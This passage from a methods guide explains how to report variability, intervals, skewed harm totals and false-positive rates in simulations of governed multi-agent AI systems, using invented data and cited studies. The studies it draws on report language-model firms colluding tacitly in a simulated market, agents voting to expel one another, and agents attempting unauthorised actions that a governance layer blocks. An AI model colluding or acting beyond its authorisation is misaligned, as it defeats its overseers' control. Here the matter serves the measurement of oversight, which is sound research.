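A much larger problem is that an SD estimated from few runs is imprecise. This made a ten-run pilot unreliable, and it is worse with five runs. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true SD with five runs extends from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. The table gives these figures for other numbers of runs, along with the t multiplier and the share of cases in which an interval of ±1.96 SE would cover the true mean.

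| Runs | Sample SD / population SD | True SD as a multiple of the estimate | t multiplier | Coverage of ±1.96 SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.225 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 1.118 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.054 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 30 | 1.017 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 2.05 | 94% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 1.98 | 95% |

If one strategy's SD over five seeds is half another's, that is weak evidence that it is more stable, because two strategies with the same true SD could easily produce such a gap.

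### What the spread is over

A report should also state what an SD was calculated across, because runs, episodes within a run, language models and whole simulated worlds vary by different amounts and for different reasons. Three recent studies report a mean and an SD in the same format, but their SDs measure quite different kinds of variation.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot controllers on 125 scenarios in simulated homes. Each scenario contains a governance problem, such as a permission that changes halfway through a task or a supervisor's order to stop. The standard deviation (SD) is "across per-episode scores", where an episode is one controller's attempt at one scenario. Much of this spread arises because some scenarios are harder than others. About a fifth are deliberate dilemmas in which no action satisfies every rule, and leaving those out would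 probably shrink the SD of the best-governed controller without any change to the controller. The SD shows how evenly a controller performs across these scenarios, but not how much the results would change if somebody reran the same 125 with new seeds.

Another study by the same group takes the SD over seeds. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, simulated a robot whose actions all pass through a governance layer, which can block an action before it starts or interrupt it midway. They ran 200 trials for each of five seeds, and the layer stopped 96.2% ± 2.7% of unauthorised actions, where 2.7 is the SD of the five seeds' percentages.

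Half the trials contain an unauthorised action, so each of those percentages already averages about a hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent and the layer stops each with probability 0.962, chance alone would give the percentages an SD of about 1.9 points. Four times as many trials per seed would reduce that to about 0.95 points. An SD over averages shrinks as researchers add trials, much as an SE does, whereas the SD of cascades per run settles on a fixed value.

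The difference matters when a study measures an effect in SDs. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the governance layer detected 61.3% ± 2.0% of violations that arose during execution, while filters that only check actions beforehand detected none. The paper reports this gap as an effect size of 43 SDs, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But that convention is meant for SDs across individual cases, and this SD is across averages of many cases. Running more trials per seed would raise the effect size further even if detection did not improve.

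(The paper also puts the SD across seeds below 2.1 points for its main measures, while its own tables show 2.7 for interception and 3.0 for recovery. The results section does not name the SD formula, but a switch of formula cannot explain the discrepancy, since dividing 2.7 by 1.118 still leaves 2.4.)

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, are the most explicit about what their error bars cover. They used their simulator, MASIM, to build a world in which 50 characters talk to one another and to their personal assistants for 15 days. They then used 1,523 questions to test different language models and memory systems on the resulting conversations. They report the mean and the sample SD over three seeds, and state that these capture only the randomness in the models' answers "within one fixed MASIM world". They did not measure how results vary from one world to another.

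That missing variation could be large. One combination of model and memory system averaged 38.1 ± 0.2, a very small spread. But in a follow-up test, a score for respecting people's permissions was between 49 and 57 with one seed and at most 5.5 with the other two, depending on whether the memory system had kept a single protected fact. Another world would contain different protected facts, and the memory system might keep more of them or none.

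More seeds in the same world would not fill this gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the equivalent problem for tests of language models, where the choice of questions varies and so do a model's answers to any one question. With W worlds in place of questions and K runs in each, the formula becomes

variance of the mean = (variance between worlds + variance within a world / K) / W

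Increasing K reduces only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of answers reduces it by more than two thirds. When W is 1, the data contain no information about the first term.

For the invented data set, a complete statement would be "6.0 cascades per run (SD 3.06, dividing by n − 1; 95% t-interval 3.8 to 8.2; ten runs, seeds 1 to 10, one simulated world)". This is longer than "6.0 ± 3.1", but in a table most of it can go in the caption.

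### Episodes within a run

Suppose each of the ten runs without governance consists of 20 episodes, for 200 episodes in total. Episodes in the same run are not independent, because a run that starts badly tends to continue badly: reputations carry over, and a faulty tool may stay in use. The twentieth episode therefore adds much less information than an episode from a new run, so dividing the SD over episodes by √200 would give the wrong SE.

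Miller corrects for this with a *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of results from the same cluster. If the clusters are runs and *s* is the score of an episode, it is

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − mean)(sⱼ − mean))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different episodes from the same run. If episodes in a run tend to be good or bad together, most of these products are positive and the SE grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

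Miller's own examples are question-and-answer tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and an error in interpreting one passage will probably lead to several wrong answers. The clustered SE on DROP was 1.34 points and the ordinary SE was 0.44, so an interval calculated without clustering by passage would have been about a third of the proper width. The ratio of clustered to ordinary SE was 1.9 for MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and only 1.1 for another reading test, so the size of the correction is hard to guess without calculating it.

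If each run has *m* episodes and any two episodes in a run have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 episodes per run and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 6.7. The 200 episodes then give about as much information as 30 independent ones, so the naive 95% interval is 2.6 times too narrow and its actual coverage is about 55%.

Formulas for clustered data work poorly with few clusters, so with ten runs it is simpler to reduce each run to one number and compute a t-interval from those ten numbers. This reduction is unnecessary if the simulator starts every trial afresh. The program in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* draws a new task, setting and violation for each trial. If nothing carries over between trials, pooling all 1,000 is valid and uses the data better than reducing them to five percentages.

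### Eight models and five seeds

All of these issues come up in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Five language-model agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units per round and starves if its catch and savings cannot cover that. In the governed runs, the agents can also write laws as short Python programs. A checker tests each proposal, the agents vote on it, and any law that passes runs automatically from then on. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents, or expel an agent.

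Rehm used eight models and five matched seeds, for 40 runs per condition. The main outcome is whether the community lasts all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the lake had plenty for everyone, self-government raised the rate from 52.5% to 75.0% of runs (21 of 40 to 30 of 40). When the lake could only just feed five agents, the rate was 5.0% with or without self-government. When it could not feed them all, the rate was 0% without self-government and 2.5% with it. The agents often proposed laws to expel members, but passed only 1.6% of these laws when the ballot named the members to be expelled.

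The results for single models come from five runs each. Rehm calls them "descriptive" and says that their bootstrap intervals show variation between seeds and are not formal tests. This caution is justified, because five failures in five runs are compatible with a strategy that works half the time. If the true success rate is p, the chance of five failures is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 2.5% only when p reaches 52%. In 31 of the 48 combinations of model, lake and governance, none of the five communities succeeded.

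Three out of five is even less informative, because it is compatible with true rates from 15% to 95%. Four of the models had this result in the plentiful lake without governance. With governance, three of them rose to five out of five and Mistral Small 4 fell to one out of five. One out of five is compatible with true rates up to 72%, so five runs are too few to show that governance harms Mistral Small 4.

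Pooling results across models helps estimate the average success rate. None of the 40 communities without governance in the poorest lake succeeded. If the runs are independent, this rules out an average success rate above about 9% across the eight models, though one of them could still have a rate of 30%.

The choice of unit also affects the main finding. A comparison of the 40 matched pairs gives p = 0.035, or 0.211 after correcting for the study's six such tests. This comparison treats the eight models as fixed and tests whether governance helped them. A claim about language models in general has only eight observations, one for each model. The changes in success rate were 80, 40, 20, 0, 40, 40, −40 and 0 percentage points, with a mean of 22.5 and an SD of 36. The 95% t-interval for the mean is −8 to 53, even on the generous assumption that eight models from four companies are a random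 sample of all models.

A follow-up experiment has a more extreme version of the same problem. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and asked the models to vote on several versions of it. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would expel immediately, and 54.7% when the expulsion came later and the ballot named nobody. With 470 matched pairs of votes, p is 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰, which rules out chance as an explanation for the difference on this law. But every vote was on the same law, as Rehm acknowledges, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between laws. The effect had the same direction in seven of the eight models, and eight coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

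### Intervals for a handful of runs

As a simple default for tests of language models, Miller recommends calculating the SE with the sample formula, reporting it in parentheses beneath the mean along with the number of questions, and using the mean ± 1.96 SE as the 95% interval. The interval relies on the *central limit theorem*, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normal even if the results themselves are not. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for large tests with simple sampling.

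Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the default error bars, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), are suitable for tests with thousands of examples but not for small, specialised ones. They find that these error bars are usually far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples, and they recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods.

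The two positions are closer than the second title suggests, because Miller also assumes a large number of questions. They differ on medium-sized tests. Miller's illustrations include HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, which is in the range where Bowyer and colleagues object. Whether Miller's formula works at that size depends largely on how close the score is to 0% or 100%. A model that solved half the problems would get a reasonable interval, while one that solved 162 would get 97.1% to 100.5%, which includes impossible values. A governance study with five or ten runs is far smaller than the tests in dispute, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning applies in full.

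The usual alternative for a mean over a few runs is the t-interval. It has exactly the stated coverage if outcomes are normal and does fairly well if they are roughly symmetrical. Its weakness is that it is wide, extending 4.30 SEs to either side of the mean with three runs, and it can include impossible values such as a negative number of cascades. Seeds 1 to 5 of the invented data set, with a mean of 5.4 and an SD of 2.30, give an interval of 2.5 to 8.3.

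The *bootstrap* needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It draws new samples from the observed runs, with repetition allowed, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of their means. There are 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five runs from seeds 1 to 5, and the resulting interval is 3.8 to 7.4, which is 63% as wide as the t-interval. This interval is too narrow because resampling cannot produce a run worse than the worst one observed. The worst of the first five runs has nine cascades, so no resample can include a run like seed 9, which has twelve. If all five runs agree, the interval has zero width. Rehm's tables contain many entries such as "12.00 ± 0.00" rounds, for models whose communities all lasted to the end, but a sixth run could still collapse.

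For the share of runs that succeed, there is a wider choice. The table shows what each method makes of five runs.

| 95% interval for the success rate | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 17% to 103% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 20% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 43% | 23% to 88% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 52% | 15% to 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0% to 46% | 22% to 88% |

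The *exact interval*, which gave the ranges for Rehm's results above, contains every success rate that the data don't clearly rule out. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary. The Wilson interval also starts from a normal approximation, but it calculates the SE from each candidate success rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed rate is zero. Its average coverage is close to 95%, though coverage can be lower for particular rates.

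A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes about the success rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. For somebody who accepts the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside a 95% Bayesian interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. With only five runs, the prior strongly affects the interval. If none of the five succeeds, a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, gives an upper limit of 46%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that is meant to be neutral, gives 38%. A researcher who uses a Bayesian interval with so few runs should report it under at least two priors.

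For most small governance studies, the t-interval is a sensible default for means and the exact or Wilson interval for success rates. All of these methods assume independent observations, so none of them gives a valid interval if 200 episodes from ten runs are counted as 200 runs.

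## Reporting cascade counts and harm totals

The t-interval works well when runs scatter fairly evenly around their mean, but harm totals seldom do. A typical set contains many runs with little harm and a few with a great deal, so the mean and SD describe hardly any single run well.

This lopsided shape, or *skew*, comes from how failures spread. Suppose each failed agent can pass its failure to two others, with a 45% chance each time, in a population too large to run out of agents. About 30% of cascades stop at the first agent, and the median cascade involves three agents. The few that keep going can become very large, which raises the mean to ten agents and the SD to 22. The power-grid records from the first section have a similar shape, since 84% of those cascades did not spread beyond the initial outages.

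### Harm totals for the same ten seeds

The harm totals below belong to the same ten seeds as the cascade counts, and they are also invented.

| Seed (invented data) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 10 | 14 | 8 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 11 | 160 | 31 | 30 |
| Circuit breaker | 7 | 11 | 6 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 150 | 19 | 25 |

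The SDs are 46.5 and 44.3. Reporting the first result as "30 ± 46.5" gives a range from −16.5 to 76.5, although harm cannot be negative. For the circuit breaker, the range starts at −19.3. The ± format suggests a symmetrical spread, which these runs don't have. When the SD of something that can't be negative exceeds its mean, the data are almost certainly skewed.

Seed 9 accounts for 53% of the total harm in the runs without governance and 60% in the runs with the circuit breaker. Nine of the ten circuit-breaker runs have harm totals below the circuit-breaker mean.

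### What to report beside the mean and SD

The most useful addition is a plot that shows every run as a point. With ten runs, this plot takes no more space than a bar with an error bar, and the reader sees seed 9 immediately. The numbers below can go in a table.

| Harm per run (invented data) | No governance | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (SD) | 30 (46.5) | 25 (44.3) |
| Median | 13 | 10 |
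| Quartiles | 10 and 30 | 7 and 19 |
| Runs with any cascade | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Runs with harm above 100 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Worst run | 160 | 150 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 160 | 150 |

The median and quartiles describe a typical run. The quartiles here are the medians of the lower and upper five runs. Other conventions give slightly different values, so a paper should state which one it uses. The share of runs with any cascade is uninformative here because every run has at least one, but it matters for a strategy that prevents cascades entirely in some runs.

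Researchers have to fix the severity threshold before they see the results. With a threshold of 100, one run in ten is severe under either strategy. At 20, the circuit breaker reduces the number of severe runs from three to two, and at 25, from three to one. Someone who chose the threshold afterwards could therefore report either no effect or a two-thirds reduction from the same twenty numbers.

How bad the worst run is depends on the number of runs. If 2% of runs end in disaster, ten runs have an 18% chance of including one, and a hundred runs have an 87% chance. Comparing strategies by their worst runs is therefore fair only if they have the same number of runs. The average of the worst tenth of runs, called *expected shortfall* in finance, is less sensitive to the number of runs and uses more of the data. With only ten runs it is the same as the worst run, but with a hundred it averages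 the worst ten.

### Keeping the mean and the worst run

The mean is still the figure to use for estimating total expected harm. An insurer covering a thousand systems that behaved like the ungoverned runs should expect total harm of about 30,000, a thousand times the mean. A thousand times the median is 13,000, less than half that total, because the median would be the same whether seed 9 had scored 16 or 16,000.

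The mean is hard to estimate from skewed data. With an SD of 46.5, estimating the mean to within 5 units takes about 330 runs, and the SD is also unreliable when a tenth of the runs account for most of it.

Seed 9 should stay in the results even though it is an outlier, because it came from the same program under the same rules as the other nine runs. Unlike a laboratory outlier, which may come from a misread instrument, a bad run in a simulation is part of the simulated system's behavior. Dropping seed 9 would cut the means to 15.6 and 11.1 and raise the circuit breaker's apparent benefit from 17% to 29%, because the breaker helps least in the run with the most harm. If the log shows a real fault, such as an event counted twice, the researcher should fix the program and rerun every seed under both strategies.

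Taking logarithms has a milder version of the same effect. The geometric mean, which is the mean of the logarithms converted back, falls 26%, from 17.3 to 12.8. This is a useful measure of the typical proportional improvement, but readers can infer little about the total from it.

### Collusion in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report both an average severity and a share of severe runs. They simulated a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by language models sell two products over many rounds. The firms can collude without exchanging messages if each takes over one product and leaves the other to its rival.

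The study compares three regimes. In the first, the firms maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contain an unenforced written ban on collusion. In the third, a program watches the quantities and warns, fines or suspends firms under published rules. Each regime had 90 runs, with six pairings of models each run five times in each of three batches.

The researchers scored each run by measuring how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product (concentration). They compared both measures with their values at the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, where neither firm could gain by changing only its own output, and assigned the run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reaches tier 4 if specialisation is more than 150% above its equilibrium value, if concentration is more than 80% above, or if specialisation is more than 100% above and concentration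 is more than 50% above.

| Collusion tier over 90 runs | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ± SD | 3.10 ± 1.06 | 3.02 ± 1.05 | 1.82 ± 0.93 |
| Median (quartiles) | 3.5 (2 to 4) | 3.0 (2 to 4) | 2.0 (1 to 2) |
| Tier 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The mean tier omits a lot of information about the runs. Without governance, the mean is 3.10 and one SD above it is 4.16, which is above the scale's maximum of 4. The mean would also be 3.10 if 90% of runs were at tier 3 and 10% at tier 4, but that market would have a fifth as many severe runs. The tiers are ranks, so averaging them assumes that the step from mild to moderate collusion matters as much as the step from strong to severe. Because the scale stops at 4, the mean also cannot show how bad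 the worst runs were.

The share of severe runs is easier to interpret. Enforcement reduced it from 45 runs in 90 to five. If the runs are independent, five in 90 is compatible with a true rate between 1.8% and 12.5%. The written ban reduced severe runs only from 45 to 40, a difference chance could easily produce. For the pair of GPT-5 Mini firms, the mean tier was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

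Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tuned the sanctions in small trials, discarding candidate rules that failed to reduce severe collusion. They then fixed the rules and collected new runs for all three regimes, so the comparison includes no runs from the tuning trials.

### The number of cascades and their size

In the invented data, the circuit breaker reduces cascades by a third, from 60 to 40, but harm by only a sixth, from 300 to 250. Harm per cascade rises from 5.0 to 6.25. At seed 9, the breaker removes three of the twelve cascades but only 10 of the 160 units of harm. It seems to prevent small cascades and leave the big ones, and the cascade count alone would not show this.

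Reports need to define the size of a cascade as well as how cascades are counted. One measure of size is *coverage*, the share of agents that a failure has reached by the end of a run. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error spreading through a star-shaped network of agents reached 80% coverage without any defence, 18% with one defence and 4% with a stricter one. In a mesh network, it reached 76%, 17% and 8%. If each run begins with one error that reaches at least one other agent, every run counts as one cascade with or without a defence, so only the coverage figures show that the defences worked.

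Other measures of size can rank the same systems differently. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) compares networks in which each agent has two, four or five neighbours.

| Neighbours per agent | Agents affected at the first step (36 tasks) | Share of other agents ever affected (12 tasks) | Depth in steps (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20.0% | 1.000 |
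| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% | 1.333 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% | 1.000 |

The network with five neighbours is the worst at the first step, ties with the four-neighbour network on the share ever affected, and ties with the two-neighbour network on depth. In all three networks, a third of the exposed agents adopted the failure at the first step, so the difference at that step comes entirely from the number of neighbours. A reader who saw only the first column might wrongly conclude that each contact is riskier in dense networks.

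A cascade's shape also matters because it determines where a strategy could intervene. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) measured real reposting cascades on the social network Bluesky. Three hateful cascades had between 2,241 and 2,929 participants and were at most six reposts deep, and 84% to 93% of participants reposted the original directly. The cascade from a harmless entertainment post had 3,919 participants and was 40 reposts deep, and only 26% reposted the original directly. A rule that stopped all reposts of reposts could therefore prevent at most 16% of the spread in the hateful cascades, but nearly three quarters of it in the harmless one.

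However, these shapes are partly guesswork because Bluesky does not record which repost a user saw. Huang assigned each reposter to the most recent earlier reposter they follow, or to the original post if they follow none. Reposts by users who found the post some other way therefore count as direct reposts, which makes a cascade look flatter than it was.

### Overdispersion and rates

If cascades occurred independently at a constant rate, the number per run would follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its mean. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are *overdispersed*. Without governance, the invented counts have a variance of 9.33 and a mean of 6.0, a ratio of 1.56. With the circuit breaker, the ratio is 5.78 / 4.0, or 1.44. (The Ω test multiplies this ratio by 100.) Ten runs are too few to show whether the underlying process is overdispersed, because Poisson counts would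 produce a ratio of at least 1.56 in about 12% of ten-run samples.

Real cascade counts will often be overdispersed, for two reasons. Some seeds create worse conditions for the whole run, such as a faulty tool that many agents rely on. Cascades can also cause further cascades, for example by damaging the reputations or records that agents use to choose partners.

An SE calculated from the runs' own SD already accounts for overdispersion, but a formula that assumes a Poisson distribution gives an SE that is too small. For the ungoverned runs, such a formula gives √(6.0 / 10) = 0.77 instead of 0.97. If the ratio of variance to mean were 10, the Poisson SE would be too small by a factor of about three.

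The usual alternative is the *negative binomial distribution*, which has an extra parameter, k:

variance = mean + mean² / k

A smaller k means more overdispersion. For the ungoverned counts, k = 36 / 3.33 = 10.8. The probability of a run with twelve or more cascades is 2.0% under the Poisson distribution and 5.1% under this negative binomial, so even mild overdispersion can more than double the expected frequency of bad runs.

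The *agent-step*, one agent active for one step, is a convenient unit for comparing rates across runs of different lengths. If each invented run has five agents and 300 steps, as in SWARM's baseline, ten runs contain 15,000 agent-steps, and the 60 cascades without the breaker are a rate of 4.0 per 1,000 agent-steps. If the circuit breaker freezes agents for a fifth of that time, its 40 cascades occur in 12,000 active agent-steps, a rate of 3.3. At the ungoverned rate, 12,000 agent-steps would have produced 48 cascades. So of the 20 cascades the breaker appears to prevent, 12 disappear because agents are active for less time and 8 because they fail less often while active.

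The cascade rate should be the total cascades across all runs divided by the total agent-steps. Averaging each run's rate would give a run that stopped after 100 agent-steps as much weight as a complete one.

### Runs that end early

A system that has shut down accumulates little harm because few or no interactions take place in it. In SWARM's adversarial scenario, four honest agents face four hostile ones. The system fails after an early phase of exploitation, and the later epochs have no interactions. Mean toxicity is still 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, because toxicity is averaged over accepted interactions and therefore covers only the period before the collapse. Total welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs, does reflect the collapse. Aiersilan and Savitt report a total of 110, compared with 181 in the baseline, even though the adversarial scenario has three more agents and a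 larger gain from each beneficial interaction.

The harm total has the opposite weakness. With SWARM's definitions, summing expected harm over accepted interactions gives

harm total = h × toxicity × number of accepted interactions

so a strategy can lower the total by making interactions safer or by preventing them. When Aiersilan and Savitt tightened the circuit breaker's threshold from 0.35 to 0.20, mean toxicity rose from 0.300 to 0.335 and welfare fell from 108.5 to 38.2. If the tighter breaker also cut accepted interactions by more than about 10%, the harm total went down while the remaining interactions got worse. Their own criteria for a successful run guard against this by requiring a minimum level of activity as well as limited toxicity.

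In Emergence World, the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but Euronews (2026) reports that its agents neglected the actions they needed to survive and all died within seven days. The Claude town's count of zero crimes covers ten agents for all 15 days, or 150 agent-days, while the GPT-5-mini town's count covers at most 70. The GPT-5-mini agents were still peaceful while alive, but the low crime total doesn't show that they died.

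Early deaths also affect how to interpret a crime curve. Akkil and colleagues plot cumulative crimes rather than rates so that bursts and plateaus stay visible. Crime in the mixed town rises quickly and then levels off, which they suggest could reflect saturation or internal restraint. A simpler possibility is that deaths left fewer agents to commit crimes, since only three of the town's ten were alive at the end. Dividing each day's crimes by the number of living agents would help distinguish these explanations.

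A study whose runs can end early should report how many did, when and why, along with the work completed, the total harm and the rate of harm while agents were active. If stopping the agents causes little disruption, a strategy that stops a dangerous system early has succeeded. But if the agents run a hospital's pharmacy, stopping them is itself harmful, and the harm scores should include that.

### Undefined results

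Some outcomes are undefined in some runs, such as average cascade size when there are no cascades, or the distribution of wealth when a town has no survivors. Akkil and colleagues therefore exclude extinct towns from their measure of inequality, since entering zero would make those towns look perfectly equal.

In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) show why the distinction matters. They studied policies that raise or lower an agent's authority, on a six-level scale, as its condition changes. They ran every policy on the same 100 simulated histories (*traces*), each 100 intervals long. The agent's condition worsens suddenly at interval 40 and starts to recover at interval 60.

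One measure is the delay between the deterioration and the first reduction in authority. The paper's own policy, TRAP, always acts in the same interval as the deterioration, so its delay is 0. A static policy never changes the agent's authority, so the paper marks its delay as "n/a". Replacing "n/a" with 0, the best possible result, would make a policy that never responds look as fast as TRAP.

The static policy also scores perfectly on stability, the share of intervals in which authority did not change. Shihab and colleagues point out that it does so only because it never acts.

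They average each measure over the traces in which the event occurred and give the number of such traces. This is good practice, but the averages can still be too favourable because the missing traces may be the slowest. A symmetric policy, which requires three consecutive readings before it moves authority in either direction, takes an average of 17.1 intervals after interval 60 to raise authority again. That average covers 99 traces. In the remaining trace, the policy had not raised authority by the end, so the delay was at least 40 intervals. Counting it as 40 gives a mean of at least 17.4. For a policy that uses only trust, five traces are missing, and the same adjustment raises the mean from 15.1 to at least 16.4. Another solution is to report the median, which can treat a missing delay as longer than any observed one without needing its exact value.

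The differences between TRAP and the symmetric policy are also skewed, so hardly any trace is close to the average. Over the 99 traces where both policies restore authority, TRAP does so 6.4 intervals sooner on average. There is no difference on 65 of those traces, and on the other 34 TRAP is about 19 intervals faster on average.

In a follow-up experiment, the agent's condition worsened gradually over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. TRAP responds only to sharp drops, so it reduced authority on four of the 100 traces with the 5-interval decline and on none with the longer declines. Delay is undefined when authority is never reduced, so it would have been nearly meaningless for TRAP here. Shihab and colleagues therefore used a measure that is defined for every trace, the number of intervals (out of 20) in which the agent held more authority than its condition justified. Under the sudden drop, this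 number was 0.8 for TRAP and 9.8 for the symmetric policy. Under the gradual declines, it was between 15.9 and 18.9 for TRAP and stayed near 10 for the symmetric policy. A study that reports an outcome that can be undefined should also report at least one that is defined for every run.

### When the event never happens

Suppose a strategy gets through 50 runs without a catastrophe. As with Rehm's five failures in five runs, the data still allow a range of true rates. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the probability p at which the chance of 50 clean runs, (1 − p)⁵⁰, falls to 5%:

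p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

The study should therefore report "0 of 50 runs; one-sided 95% upper bound 5.8%". A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 6%. (A two-sided interval has a higher upper limit, 7.1%, so the report has to name the method.)

A bound of 5.8% is weak reassurance. If one run represents a month of operation, a system with a 5.8% chance of catastrophe per run would have about a 51% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. With language-model agents, that many runs soon become too expensive.

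Researchers can study rare catastrophes with fewer runs by making them more common in the simulation and correcting for it afterwards. One way to do this is to force a fault into every run. *MA-Mesh* (2026) injects a sudden halt, a corrupted prompt or a corrupted message into at least one agent per run, which avoids runs in which nothing goes wrong. The results therefore show how well a system copes once something has failed, and should not be read as failure rates for ordinary operation.

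To estimate the overall collapse rate, the researcher multiplies the collapse rate in runs with the fault forced by the probability of the fault. In an invented example, a fault occurs in one run in 10,000, and 30 of 1,000 runs with the fault forced end in collapse. The overall estimate is 0.0001 × 0.03, or three collapses per million runs. It would take about a million ordinary runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one collapse. The method works only if the probability of the fault is known, and it misses collapses that begin in any other way.

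*Importance sampling* is more general. The simulator makes the fault more common, say 10% instead of 0.01%, and weights each run by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Runs with the fault count for 0.001 each, and runs without it for about 1.11. The estimate therefore includes collapses that begin without the fault.

*Splitting* estimates the probability of a rare collapse in stages, without changing the fault probabilities. The researcher runs the simulation until some runs reach a dangerous intermediate state, such as half the agents failing, and then continues many copies of those runs with new random numbers. If 1% of runs reach that state and 1% of the copies go on to total collapse, the overall probability is one in 10,000. A few hundred runs at each stage can give a rough estimate, whereas 500 ordinary runs would have about a 95% chance of containing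 no collapse. The method depends on choosing an intermediate state that most collapses pass through, and it helps little when a catastrophe happens in a single step.

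## Reporting false-positive rates

A strategy can lower total harm by stopping agents from doing anything, so a study also has to report how often the strategy blocked harmless actions. Researchers calculate this percentage in several ways, and their results for the same log can differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

### Four counts and four rates

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions under some strategy and 100 of the actions are harmful. The counts are invented.

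| Invented data | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from this table:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that the strategy blocks: 1,998 / 99,900 = 2.0%.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful actions that it blocks: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- *Precision* is the share of blocked actions that were harmful: 90 / 2,088 = 4.3%.
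- The *false discovery rate* is the share of blocked actions that were harmless: 1,998 / 2,088 = 95.7%.

The false-positive rate and recall each use one row of the table, while precision and the false discovery rate use the "Blocked" column and add up to 100%. In the table, 4.3% of blocks are correct, but a reader told only that the false-positive rate is 2% may conclude that 98% are.

### One name for different quantities

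Papers on governing agents use "false-positive rate" for several things besides the share of harmless actions blocked. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing an economy of agents, it is the chance that an honest adjudicator sets off an alarm within 30 days. An alarm goes off when an adjudicator approves 20 projects in a row. An honest adjudicator who approves 85% of projects has a 3.9% chance (0.85²⁰) of approving all 20 in a single stretch, and one who approves 90% has a 12% chance. Over 100 decisions in the 30 days, the adjudicator who approves 85% has about a 43% chance of at least one such streak.

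*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, defines the false-positive rate as the chance that an honest or malfunctioning agent receives a sanction at or above a set level. Quarantine does not count as a sanction, so a system could quarantine half its honest agents and still report a rate of zero.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether language models can apply 23 rules against hazardous actions, and it sensibly reports two rates separately. The false-positive rate measures how often a rule wrongly flags an action. The "unnecessary interruption rate" is the share of clean actions that at least one rule flags. If each of the 23 rules independently flagged 1% of clean actions, together they would interrupt 21% of clean actions.

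### The cross-vendor trust study

The study by Sharma and colleagues, the source of the earlier example of a faulty antenna tool, reports a false-positive rate of 31.7%, but this figure is a false discovery rate.

The researchers simulated three vendors with 15 agents and 30 tools that depend on one another. Each tool has a trust score. When one tool degrades, the system also deducts points from the tools that depend on it. A tool whose score falls too far loses some of its permissions. A *damping factor* shrinks the deduction with each step away from the original fault. At the default of 0.5, direct dependents lose half the initial penalty and their dependents lose a quarter.

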